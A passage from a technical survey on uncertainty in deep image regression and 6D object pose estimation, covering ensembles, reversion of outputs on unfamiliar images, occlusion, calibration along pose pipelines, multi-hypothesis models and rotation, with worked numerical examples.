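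The test supports ensembles, but less strongly than it first appears to. The ensemble agreed best with the error under rotation and changes in brightness, but not under occlusion. It also started with an RMSE about 65 times smaller than that of plain dropout, so the quality of its uncertainty is hard to separate from the quality of its training. The gap between dropout's spread and its error depends partly on the dropout rate, and a different rate might have reduced it. Wursthorn and colleagues judged agreement from the plotted curves. They report no coverage for the perturbed images, and no repeated training runs that would show how much the curves vary by chance.

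They nevertheless considered ensembles the most promising method for 6D pose estimation, and Wursthorn and colleagues applied them to that task in 2024. Later work at the same institute suggests that the finished system need not run an ensemble. In *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, Landgraf (2025) used distillation, training a single network to reproduce an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, and combined this with training on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. On street scenes and indoor images, the network's uncertainties for depth and object classes were at least as good as those of a deep ensemble, with about a tenth of the computation. This reduces computation only when the network is in use, because the ensemble it learns from must still be trained.

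## Why uncertainty can fall far from the training data

As the squares in the controlled test approached the border of the frame, the networks' predictions drifted back toward the middle and their spread fell. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar drift in networks trained for different tasks. The less an image resembled the training data, the closer the output tended to come to a fixed value, usually near the constant output that would minimize the training loss. They call this "reversion to the optimal constant solution".

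That solution is the mean training label only for squared error. For a Gaussian head, it is the mean and variance of the training labels, and for a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training set.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They used cross-entropy for ordinary classification, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood for regression, and squared error for a task in which the network predicts the reward for each possible answer. The image networks were all convolutional. The only transformer, the language model DistilBERT, processed the reviews, so the experiments do not show whether image transformers revert in the same way.

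To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The classifier's average score is 0.5 if it cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution under all three losses.

Only two of the datasets involve real regression, and the networks for both have Gaussian heads. In UTKFace, the network estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face, and the researchers blurred the test images to make them unlike the training images. SkinLesionPixels, which Gustafsson and colleagues had used to test coverage, contains magnified photographs of skin lesions, and its training and test patients come from different countries.

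For these datasets, the distance to the constant solution is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which combines the mean and the variance into one number, so it can fall even when the predicted uncertainty doesn't rise. Suppose the constant solution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 18, and a network predicts 30 with a standard deviation of 2. The divergence is 3.1. If the standard deviation rises to 18 and the mean stays at 30, the divergence falls to 1.4. If the mean instead drops to 0 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the divergence still falls, to 1.7. This second case is dangerous because the network reports low uncertainty for an answer that doesn't depend on the image.

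Kang and colleagues plotted the networks' predictions for two simpler problems. They trained networks on unrotated handwritten digits (MNIST) and on clean photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), with continuous labels for the Gaussian head, then tested them on sixes rotated by increasing angles and on automobiles with increasing noise. The predictions moved towards the constant solution, and the Gaussian head's predicted variance rose, as it should, though the regression task was rather artificial.

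### How the image loses its influence

Each layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which is the same for every image. A trained W produces large outputs for feature vectors in a few directions and small outputs for the rest. The feature vectors of training images lie mostly along those few directions.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that as rotation or noise made images less familiar, a smaller share of the features' squared length lay along the main directions of W. The product Wφ also shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew from layer to layer. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of three layers passes on 90% of the squared length of familiar features and 50% of that of unfamiliar ones. After three layers, 73% of the familiar signal is left but only 12.5% of the unfamiliar signal, so the biases largely determine the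 output for unfamiliar images.

This does not yet explain why the biases should produce the optimal constant solution rather than another constant. To check that they do, the researchers set the features near the end of the network to zero and computed the output from the remaining biases. The output was close to the optimal constant solution for a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model. The researchers do not report this check for a Gaussian head.

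A short calculation shows why the match is plausible but not guaranteed. For an output layer trained on squared error, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias to zero gives

b = ȳ − Σ wᵢh̄ᵢ

where the bars denote averages over the training set. The bias equals the mean label only if the feature contributions average to zero. Squared error does not force them to, so a network could also revert to a constant some way from the mean label.

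The same trends in the features appeared in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. They also appeared in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, whether they used batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found that the last-layer features collapse onto as many directions as the network has outputs, and that the output weights span the same directions. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found such a collapse in earlier layers too, including in a ResNet-34 that estimates age from UTKFace photographs and a ResNet-18 that estimates speed and steering angle from simulated driving scenes.

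For a single output such as age, only one feature direction then matters. A standard ResNet-34 has 512 features before its output layer, so a random feature vector would have on average 1/512 of its squared length along that direction. Real unfamiliar features are not random, and Rangamani and Unal did not test perturbed images, but the calculation shows how little of an unfamiliar signal could reach the output.

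However, collapse cannot be the whole explanation. Both studies found that collapse requires regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Kang and colleagues trained their UTKFace and SkinLesionPixels networks without weight decay, and the outputs still reverted. A weaker alignment may be enough to cause this, or another cause may contribute.

Work on classifiers supports the claim that unfamiliar images have small features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images tend to have features closer to zero than familiar ones do. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) consider a class absent from the training data whose average features are orthogonal to the directions that the trained classes use. They prove that each late training step multiplies those features by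 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the initial settings of Kang's CIFAR-10 network, halving the features would take about 69,000 steps. This is slow, so weight decay probably isn't the main reason that unfamiliar images have small features.

### What the proofs cover

Kang and colleagues' theory covers much simpler networks than an image regressor. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs into two classes and are trained in infinitely small steps until they fit every example. Given enough data, the features of the training data keep a minimum average size in every layer. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer also comes close to passing on only one direction of its input. If an image's features have only a small component along that direction in any layer, the output should be small. The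 hypothesis that unfamiliar images lack this component rests on the measurements, not on the proof.

The printed bound on the output is also weaker than this description suggests. One of its terms approaches a constant instead of zero as the number of layers grows, so the bound does not force the output to zero even when the features have zero length along the important direction. The corresponding term in a sharper inequality earlier in the proof does approach zero, so the bound can probably be fixed.

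A separate result applies to networks with a single bias, added to the output. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same balance of classes as the whole training set. None of the proofs covers regression, convolutional networks or a predicted variance.

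### What happens to each uncertainty estimate

If every member of an ensemble reverts to the same constant, the spread of their predictions is small. For example, five networks might be trained to predict an object's horizontal position from labels with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 18 px. In an unfamiliar image, the object is at 60 px and the networks predict 1.0, −0.5, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.8 px. The mean prediction is 0.1 px and the spread is about 0.8 px. The error is about 60 px, or 72 times the spread.

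A Gaussian head that reverts completely returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 18 px. That is far better, but the true position is still 3.3 standard deviations away, well outside the 90% interval of ±30 px. The usual ensemble formula, which adds the members' predicted variances to their disagreement, also gives about 18 px and so avoids the collapse in this example. The disagreement alone, which Wursthorn and colleagues plotted for the squares, does collapse.

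A fully reverted Gaussian head is overconfident when the label lies outside the training range, which is why 18 px is too small here. The same head is calibrated when a perturbation such as heavy noise makes the image useless but the objects are still distributed as they were in training. In that case 18 px is the right size, and if the labels are Gaussian, the 90% intervals will cover about 90% of them.

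The spread of an ensemble can also rise before it falls, because networks with different starting weights may revert at different rates. Suppose a moderately unfamiliar image also shows an object at 60 px, and the five networks return 90, 60, 50, 30 and 20% of that value, or 54, 36, 30, 18 and 12 px. The spread is then 14.7 px and the error is 30 px. In the first example, where all five networks had reverted almost completely, the error was twice as large but the spread was only 0.8 px. A rule that rejects any image with a spread above 5 px would therefore reject the moderately unfamiliar image and accept the extreme one. Rescaling the spread cannot fix this, because the image with the larger error would still have the smaller spread.

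With Monte Carlo dropout just before the output layer, the variance is proportional to Σ wᵢ²hᵢ², where hᵢ are the features and wᵢ are their output weights. The variance falls if the features shrink, but features can also stay large and cancel, in which case the output reverts while the variance stays large. For example, two features of 3 with weights 1 and −1 contribute 3 − 3 = 0 to the output, but Σ wᵢ²hᵢ² is 18.

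With assumed density filtering, once the features are so small that the biases determine which ReLU units are active, the output variance approaches the same fixed value for all such images. That value can be higher or lower than the variance for images similar to the training data, because the method does not tie the variance to the error.

This reasoning fits the fall in spread near the border in the squares test, but it is an inference, because Wursthorn and colleagues did not measure the size of the features or the contribution of the biases. Their network may also have had a more specific weakness, because its output layer has separate weights for each cell of the feature map and the outer cells contained almost only background during training. Training may therefore never have fitted the outer cells' weights to the position of a square.

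Whether reversion is harmful depends partly on what the constant means. Kang and colleagues used reversion deliberately in a classification task with ten classes, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. The average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network that predicts rewards therefore abstains more often as it reverts, because the 0 for abstaining is higher than the −3.5 for any class.

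A position regressor trained on squared error has no such cautious option, because its constant output is an ordinary position in the middle of the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider such an output in some respects more dangerous than one that grows without limit, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion.

### Images that push outputs away from the constant

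Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial images, which are made by altering the pixels in whichever direction most increases the network's loss. On MNIST, these images produced larger features than normal images did, and outputs farther from the constant solution. The researchers suggest that the alteration aligns the features more closely with the weights.

The other exception is impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Blurring the UTKFace photographs shrank the age network's features and moved its output towards the constant, but impulse noise had the opposite effect. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The researchers say they are not sure why the two perturbations differ, or which properties of unfamiliar data determine when reversion occurs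 and how far it goes.

An engineer could treat unusually small features as a warning when the ensemble spread is low, but this check can miss impulse noise, which makes the features larger.

An input can also be unfamiliar because its values are too large. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the output, since each layer only multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero. So even in the kind of network Kang's proofs cover, making a familiar picture extremely bright moves the output away from zero.

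Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a more general version for infinitely wide, fully connected networks. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the outputs grow without limit far from the data. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound. This expected output is the average over random starting weights, which is what an infinitely large ensemble would predict, so the bound does not directly limit how much the members disagree. The bounded output may also be far from the mean label.

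Their test on UTKFace shows that a network can stop well short of reverting to a constant prediction. They trained on faces from four ethnic categories and tested on a fifth. A constant prediction would have explained none of the variance in age. The best version, with one normalization layer, explained 68% in the familiar categories and 47% in the new one.

Ziomek and colleagues reconcile their theorem with reversion by noting that when inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the condition that guarantees unbounded outputs is rarely met. Their theory also suggests that a wide ReLU network responds almost uniformly to inputs of fairly small magnitude, even though most of them are unlike the training data.

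Rocha and colleagues similarly expect outputs to diverge in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization, but accept that reversion occurs with high-dimensional inputs. In their example, a ReLU network trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3 continues in a nearly straight line beyond that range, with a slope of about 6. It therefore returns roughly 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. Complete reversion would give about 3, the average of x² over the training range. Normalization alone doesn't separate the two cases, though, because Kang's networks without it showed the same shrinking features.

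Ensembles may behave better where outputs diverge, because small differences between the members' slopes grow into large disagreements. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) offers some support from a fluid dynamics regression task without images. Outside the training region, a deep ensemble's uncertainty followed the trend of the error better than Monte Carlo dropout's did. The ensemble was overconfident at the edge of the training data, whereas the spread in the squares test was still rising as the squares left the training region.

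Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer that is unrelated to the mean label. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks for graph data. Errors grew under covariate shift, but the members still made very similar predictions, and the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) questions what the networks' disagreement measures. It proves that in some training regimes, such as training across many related tasks, the disagreement can fall to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains. For networks that fit one fixed dataset, as in an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement is randomness left over from the starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. If that result carries over to image regressors, a different setting could change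 the 0.8 px spread in the example to 0.4 or 3 px without the networks having learned any more or less about where the object is.

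## Occlusion and object pose

The visible part of a partly hidden object can look much as it did in training, so a network may return a specific, confident and wrong answer. A wholly unfamiliar image might instead make it revert to a constant output. In 6D pose estimation, the size of the error depends on which part of the object is hidden and how each stage of the system handles the missing part.

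### Bias and ambiguity

Occlusion can shift an estimate in a consistent direction. When something hides the rightmost 10 px of a 40 px wide square, a network that returns the middle of the visible part places the square's centre 5 px too far left. The networks in the squares test may have done this. Similarly, a network that estimates distance from apparent width and places a 40 px wide object at 1 m would place the same object at 1.33 m when only 30 px are visible. An ensemble does not reveal such a bias if all its members have learned the same shortcut.

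Robots seem to cope better with random errors in object position than with constant ones. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to fit two parts together with a single robot hand. During training, the object positions it received had random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. When they raised this to 3 cm, performance stayed above 60% on both tasks. On one task, assembling a syringe, a large enough constant offset made the controller perform worse than a version that received no object positions. The offsets represented errors such as those from poor camera calibration, but an object hidden on the same side in every frame could bias the estimates similarly.

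Occlusion can also remove whatever distinguishes one pose from another. Suppose a camera looks down at a mug. Clutter hides the mug's left and right sides, and no handle is visible at the front or back, so the handle must point left (−90°) or right (90°). If both were equally common in training, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0°, with the handle pointing toward the camera, where the image shows no handle. A Gaussian head would learn a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 90°. Its 90% interval of ±148° includes both possible answers, so the uncertainty is suitably large, but the predicted density is highest at an impossible orientation. An ensemble trained on squared error may do worse, since its members can all predict about 0° with almost no spread.

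Averaging angles can give the wrong orientation even when the possible orientations are close together. If a mug's body hides its handle, the handle might point anywhere from 150° to 210°. On a scale from −180° to 180°, half of these angles fall between 150° and 180° and the other half between −180° and −150°, so their average is 0°. Averaging the sines and cosines of the angles fixes this, but it doesn't help when the handle is equally likely to point left or right, because both averages are then zero and give no direction.

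### Blank patches and real objects

Experiments often simulate occlusion with a blank patch, as in tests on masked images of people and animals. A patch only removes evidence, whereas a real occluding object also adds misleading evidence through its own edges, colours and depths. A hand is especially difficult because it often moves with the object it holds.

In *You Only Touch Once*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their touch-based system with FoundationPose, a network that estimates and tracks an object's pose from colour and depth images and a 3D model. They recorded four objects both in clear view and with a person's hand covering more than half of the object's area in the image. In their example of an occluded drill, FoundationPose's estimate drifted onto the hand or settled on a wrong viewpoint. A blank patch could also lead to a wrong viewpoint by hiding the features that rule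 it out, but the estimate would have no other object to drift onto.

Pei and colleagues used FoundationPose to track the parts in their robot hand and added a check that prevents the tracker from drifting onto the hand. The check compares the predicted depth of the object's centre with the depth that the camera measures there, and rejects the estimate if the two disagree. However, it probably also rejects correct estimates whenever a finger covers the object's centre.

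### Measuring visibility

Papers define the percentage of occlusion differently. Ye and colleagues measured the share of the object's area in the image that the hand covered. *VisuoTactile 6D Pose Estimation of an In-Hand Object* (2026) instead measures the share of points on the whole 3D model that the camera cannot see. Roughly half the surface of a simple solid object faces away from the camera, so by this measure the object is about 50% occluded even with nothing in front of it. At 80% occlusion, something hides about three fifths of the side facing the camera.

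The network in that study combines images with touch, and its results are grouped by occlusion level: below 80%, 80% to 85%, and above 85%. Its position error held steady as occlusion increased, but its angular error grew considerably under heavy occlusion. The difference fits the mug example, since a small visible part can show where an object is without showing which way it faces. The angular error was still lower than that of a vision-only version. The comparison does not cover uncertainty.

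Averages over a whole test set can hide the effect of occlusion, because most test objects are easy to see. The usual score, average recall, is the share of poses that are accurate enough, averaged over several measures and thresholds. In *WALDO*, Pakdamansavoji, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a correction to this score. They sort the test objects into ten bands by the fraction visible, compute recall in each band and average the results. For example, if 91% of the objects are in the most visible band, with a recall of 0.9, and each of the other nine bands holds 1%, with a recall of 0.5, ordinary recall is 0.86 but the average over the bands is 0.54.

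The gap can be just as large in practice. On YCB-V, a dataset of everyday objects, WALDO's recall was 0.87 by the ordinary score and 0.56 by the new one. Over five datasets from BOP, the standard benchmark for 6D object pose, the two scores were 0.73 and 0.56. The new score can also separate systems with the same ordinary recall. FRTPose and FreeZe both had an ordinary recall of 0.82, but FRTPose scored 0.70 over the visibility bands and FreeZe 0.66. However, chance affects the new score more, because a band with few objects counts as much as a full one.

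### Errors along the pipeline

WALDO is also the name of the pose estimator that Pakdamansavoji and colleagues built for objects absent from its training data. It needs a 3D model of the object and an image with depth data. It follows the usual pipeline of detection, matching and pose solving, but it matches 3D points in the image to points on the model. It then computes several candidate poses, refines them and keeps the best. A mistake at any stage can cause errors in later ones, so the researchers changed one stage at a time to see which mattered most.

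WALDO scored 0.56 over the visibility bands with the best of three detectors and 0.70 with perfect detections, so the detector accounts for 0.14 of the shortfall from a perfect score and the later stages for the other 0.30. The detector did much worse on hidden objects. Its average precision, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, was 0.51 over all objects but 0.22 when each visibility band counted equally. *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots, also found that pose accuracy depends on how well the earlier stage outlines the object. If the detector misses an object, the later stages produce neither a pose nor an uncertainty estimate.

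The matching stage handles occlusion explicitly. The network scores every pairing of an image point with a model point, and it can also match a model point to "occluded" or an image point to "background". Hidden points therefore don't have to match anything visible, and the pose comes from a weighted fit to the remaining pairs. A simpler version that matched image features directly and used RANSAC to discard bad matches scored 0.33. The learned matching and weighted fit raised the score to 0.54. This is the largest gain in the study, although both the matching and the solver changed. It suggests that learning which points are hidden works better than discarding bad matches afterwards.

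The other changes made much less difference. A second round of matching uses 2,048 points, and drawing more of them from the visible parts raised the score from 0.49 to 0.50 on LM-O, a dataset of heavily occluded household objects. On the same dataset, the score was 0.493 with one candidate pose, 0.490 with two, 0.505 with eight and 0.499 with 32. Repeated refinement first lowered the score, from 0.493 after one step to 0.481 after two, and then raised it to 0.502 after 32. The researchers think that early steps move a pose away from a poor solution before it reaches a better one. However, they report no repeated runs or error bars, so differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance.

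### Calibration along the pipeline

In 2024, Wursthorn and colleagues examined how uncertainty changes along a similar pipeline, SurfEmb. It uses one network to assign 12 numbers to each pixel of the object and another to do the same for each point on the 3D model, then matches pixels to points with similar values. The researchers took the mean and standard deviation of their ten networks' outputs at each stage.

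To evaluate the result, they measured the area between the reliability diagram and the diagonal line of perfect calibration. A score of 100% means no area and 0% means an area of 0.25. On T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts with little surface texture, the matching network scored 96.0%. Stated and observed probabilities therefore differed by one percentage point on average. The scores for the poses were lower:

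| Output | T-LESS | YCB-V |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixel-to-model matching | 96.0% | not reported |
| Orientation, unrefined | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Orientation, after local refinement | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Position, before depth refinement | 65.2% | 33.6% |
| Position, after depth refinement | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The lowest score, 33.6%, corresponds to an average difference of about 17 percentage points. Local refinement reduced the position score by only 3.1 points on T-LESS and 0.8 points on YCB-V, so most of the loss occurred before refinement. On T-LESS, it must have occurred mainly when the solver turned the matches into a pose. The paper gives no score for the matches on YCB-V, so they may already have been poorly calibrated.

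More accurate poses did not always have better uncertainty estimates. On T-LESS, refinement with depth images raised the average recall of the ensemble's mean pose from 0.666 to 0.823 but lowered the calibration score for position. On YCB-V, recall and calibration both improved. Wursthorn and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work. On T-LESS, refinement may have moved all ten poses towards the same surface in the depth image, reducing their spread faster than their error.

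The score also depends on how orientation is represented. For the same unrefined poses on T-LESS, it was 90.5% with an axis and angle of rotation but 76.7% with quaternions, which use four numbers. That difference is larger than the loss from local refinement. The score is also scaled to an area of 0.25, which is the maximum only if errors fall equally on both sides of the prediction. If all the predictions were confident and shifted the same way, the area could reach 0.5 and the score −100%. A low score can therefore come from a spread that is too small or too large, or from a bias of the kind that occlusion causes.

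These tests provide little evidence about heavy occlusion. To separate the ensemble's uncertainty from the detector's mistakes, the researchers cropped each object using its true location, which removes a stage where WALDO lost much of its accuracy. They also included only objects that were at least 10% visible and covered at least 1,024 pixels, the same limits as in training. They describe the excluded objects as an out-of-domain test set but report no results for them. They also do not break down the calibration scores by visibility for the included objects.

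Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener (2025), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation*, added Gaussian variance outputs to a network that predicts the pose directly. They moved a simulated camera around a mug at a distance of 1 m. When the mug's handle was not clearly visible, the rotation error increased and the predicted uncertainty increased with it, as it should.

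The predicted uncertainty did not increase enough. The 95% intervals for the three components of the mug's rotation had reported coverage of 70%, 95% and 23%. Jantos and colleagues note that a mug is almost symmetrical, and coverage was also low for scissors, which are nearly symmetrical too. The printed formula gives an interval of only ±0.82σ, which would cover 59% of the true values if the Gaussian were right, but 23% is far below even that. The mug itself hid the handle in this test, so the result does not include the effect of misleading evidence that another object can introduce.

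The predicted uncertainties still helped tell good estimates from bad ones. In five simulated flights past several objects, Jantos and colleagues used them to weight the pose estimates and reject the most uncertain. The flying robot's average orientation error was 11.7°, compared with 25.5° when they used a fixed uncertainty.

### Disagreement between different models

Networks with the same design and training images can make the same mistake about an occluded object. To make shared mistakes less likely, Shi, Zhu and colleagues compared two or three pose models with different designs, training images or both in *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation* (2020). They placed the object's 3D model in each of two predicted poses and measured the average distance between corresponding points. A large distance means that the two predictions differ in where the object is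 or which way it faces.

A rank correlation measured how well disagreement between models ranked images by error, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for none. For one model on real pictures of toy groceries, the correlation was 0.26 using the model's own confidence score and 0.55 using its disagreement with a second model. For a model trained with a different image generator, the best pair reached 0.68, while all three models together reached 0.62, so adding a model can make the ranking worse. The method also doesn't prevent two different models from making the same mistake.

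A robot also used the disagreement to choose a view. It looked at a cluttered table from six positions and grasped the target object using the pose from the view with the least disagreement. In 20 attempts per method, it achieved a stable grasp 90% of the time, compared with 35% and 25% for two methods based on a single model. (The paper's introduction and its results table assign these two figures to opposite methods.) Twenty attempts is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In simulated scenes, though, the chosen view had an average error of 3.5 cm, compared with 1.0 cm for the best available view.

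Shi and colleagues do not report results separately by occlusion, so the gain may partly come from avoiding other problems, such as unfamiliar lighting. Their score is a single number that helps to choose between views. Unlike the output of a multi-hypothesis model, it does not describe which poses remain possible.

### Several hypotheses instead of one

A multi-hypothesis model can return both possible orientations of the mug without averaging them. Jin, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *SE(3)-PoseFlow*, do this with flow matching, a method that moves random poses step by step towards plausible ones. In training, they draw a random starting pose and construct a path from it to the correct pose. The network receives the image and a pose part of the way along the path, and learns to predict the velocity that leads to the end. For positions, the path is a straight line:

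pₜ = (1 − t)p₀ + tp₁

Here p₀ is the random start, p₁ is the correct position and t runs from 0 to 1. Rotations follow the shortest turn between the two orientations.

The loss is still a squared error, but it applies to the velocity at a particular intermediate pose. If the mug's handle could point to −90° or 90°, an intermediate pose close to 90° was probably moving toward 90°. The network therefore learns to move poses close to 90° toward 90°, and those close to −90° toward −90°. In use, it starts from 50 random poses and takes about five steps with each. The results form one cluster if the picture determines the pose, and several if it does not.

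Many robots need a single pose, so Jin and colleagues also select one of the hypotheses. They either take the largest cluster or score each pose by how well the 3D model fits the measured points. On YCB-V, the best scoring method raised the share of poses within 5° and 5 cm of the truth from 40.2% to 45.4%. This method cannot separate poses that fit the visible points equally well. On LM-O, 53.7% of poses were within 10° and 5 cm, compared with 48.2% for GenPose, an earlier model that also produces several hypotheses.

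A robot can grasp an object more reliably by considering several pose hypotheses than by choosing one. A grasp from the side at a mug's handle works only if the handle is where the robot expects it, but a grasp from above works for every orientation of the mug. Jin and colleagues averaged a grasp planner's recommended movements across all the pose hypotheses, which favoured grasps from above when the handle was hidden. With the handle visible, the robot succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts using several hypotheses and in 9 of 10 using one. With the handle hidden behind the mug, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts using several hypotheses and in 6 of 10 using one.

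This supports the idea but does not establish the size of the benefit. All 40 attempts used the same mug, and if the two methods were equally good when the handle is hidden, a difference of at least three successes would occur about 30% of the time. The paper describes the uncertainty as calibrated but does not report coverage, so it is unclear whether orientations that appear in 30% of the samples are correct 30% of the time.

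WALDO uses its candidate poses only to help it recover from a bad start. It keeps just one at the end, so a robot that uses this pose receives no indication when another fitted almost as well.

### Training with artificial occlusion

Engineers can also deliberately degrade the training data to prepare a network for occlusion. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues blurred the depth images, added noise and deleted random regions. To imitate detector errors, they enlarged the object masks, cut them with straight lines or removed parts of their interior. They also left out some views of the 3D model, so that parts of its surface were missing. Together, these changes raised WALDO's score over the visibility bands from 0.54 to 0.55.

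Artificial occlusion could still be useful elsewhere, even though the gain here was small. If objects already partly hid one another in the original training scenes, the additional examples may have taught the network little. The changes also did not affect WALDO's detector, because its models are trained separately. They delete or distort information without adding a hand or another object, so they do not directly teach the network to distinguish an occluder from its target.

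Training on more occluded examples can correct a bias in a network's predictions, but the network still cannot determine where a mug's handle points when the handle is hidden. With enough such examples, a Gaussian head can learn to predict a larger variance, and a multi-hypothesis model can learn which orientations remain possible. A network that returns a single pose and minimizes squared error learns only to return the average of those orientations more consistently.

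## Rotation of the image

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees hides nothing and keeps every brightness value. Many image regressors still make large errors on the rotated image because their filters don't rotate with the object's edges.

### Why convolution does not follow a rotation

Ordinary convolution follows shifts but not rotations. For an image f, a filter ψ and a rotation R, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive

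(Rf) ⋆ ψ = R(f ⋆ R⁻¹ψ)

where ⋆ means sliding the filter over the picture, multiplying and adding. The left side is the feature map of the rotated picture. The right side is a rotated feature map of the original picture, but made with a filter turned the opposite way. So the feature map turns with the picture only if the filter turns too.

A 3×3 filter with a column of −1s, a column of 0s and a column of 1s outputs 3 × 10 = 30 on a vertical edge where the brightness rises by 10. Rotating the image by 90° makes the edge horizontal, so each row of pixels is constant and the output is 0. Rotating the filter with the image restores the output to 30.

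A network can also learn rotated copies of the same filter. Rotating the image then moves the value 30 from one feature map to another. This preserves the information, but the later layers still have to treat the two maps alike, which training on upright images does not require.

### What should happen to the answer

How a network's prediction should change when the image is rotated depends on the label. A cell count should stay the same, as should the position of a square that rotates about its own centre. The position of a keypoint, such as a person's elbow, should move with the image. If the label is an angle, the prediction should change by the angle of rotation.

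Suppose a keypoint lies 30 px to the right of the image centre and 10 px above it, at (30, 10). Rotating the image a quarter turn counterclockwise moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the keypoint moves to (−10, 30). A network that still predicts (30, 10) is off by √(40² + 20²), or about 44.7 px. If the prediction stays the same, rotating the image by θ gives an error of 2r sin(θ/2) for a keypoint at distance r from the centre. Here r is 31.6 px, so the error is 5.5 px for a 10° rotation and 63.2 px for a half turn. The error is zero for a keypoint at the exact centre, so a test on centred objects can make a network look far more robust than it is.

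The predicted uncertainty should rotate with the image. If a keypoint has a standard deviation of 1 px horizontally and 5 px vertically, a 90° rotation swaps the two. After a 45° rotation, both are √13, or about 3.6 px, and the errors in x and y are strongly correlated. A Gaussian head that outputs one variance per coordinate cannot represent that correlation.

### Side effects of rotating a picture

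Rotating an image resamples it unless the angle is a multiple of 90°. The new pixels fall between the old ones, so software computes each as a weighted average of its neighbours. This blurs fine detail and weakens noise. A new pixel midway between four old ones has half the noise of each, if their noise is independent. *RaCo* (2026), which presents a detector of distinctive image points, gives resampling as one reason why many such detectors perform best at multiples of 90°. Another is that engineers often train them only on quarter turns.

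Rotating a square picture by 45° in a fixed frame cuts off 17% of the original and leaves the same share of the frame empty, usually filled with black. A loss of accuracy might then come from the missing corners or the black edges rather than from the rotation itself. For this reason, *GMR-Conv* (2025), a study of rotation-equivariant filters, compares feature maps only inside a central circle.

Such traces can also make a network seem more accurate than it is. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far an upright photograph had been rotated. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 × 8 px and leaves a faint grid that rotates with the image. One network inferred much of the angle from this grid. Its average error on the test photographs was 2.84°, but rose to 24.45° when Woehrer saved the same rotated photographs again as JPEGs, which laid an upright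 grid over the rotated one.

Woehrer confirmed that the network can use the JPEG grid to estimate rotation by testing it on patches of random noise, which have no upright orientation. When the noise carried a strong, rotated JPEG grid, 96% of the network's predictions were within 5° of the grid's angle or of an angle a multiple of 90° from it, compared with 11% expected by chance. Saving every training picture again after rotation largely removed this shortcut.

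### Angles as targets

The ordinary mean and standard deviation can be wrong for angles. If two nearly identical images are labelled 1° and 359°, the labels are only 2° apart, but their mean is 180° and their standard deviation is 179°. A Gaussian head trained on such images would learn these values. Likewise, an ensemble whose members predict 1° and 359° would seem to disagree almost completely.

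Circular statistics starts from the averages of the cosines and sines, C and S, which give the mean direction. The length

R = √(C² + S²)

measures agreement, from 0 when the directions cancel out to 1 when they coincide. For 1° and 359°, the mean direction is 0° and R is 0.9998. The circular standard deviation, √(−2 ln R), comes to 1.0° after conversion from radians.

A picture barely changes as it turns from 359° to 1°, but a single output between 0 and 360 has to jump from one end of its range to the other. Changing the loss alone doesn't solve this problem. Across 16 pretrained networks and a small set of photographs, Woehrer found a median error of 15.4° for a single output with a loss that measures the shorter way round the circle, compared with 2.6° for two outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The lowest median error, 1.9°, came from dividing the circle into 360 bins and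 giving partial credit for bins near the correct one.

### Von Mises outputs

The von Mises distribution is the usual counterpart of the Gaussian on a circle. Its density at the angle φ is

p(φ) = exp(κ cos(φ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

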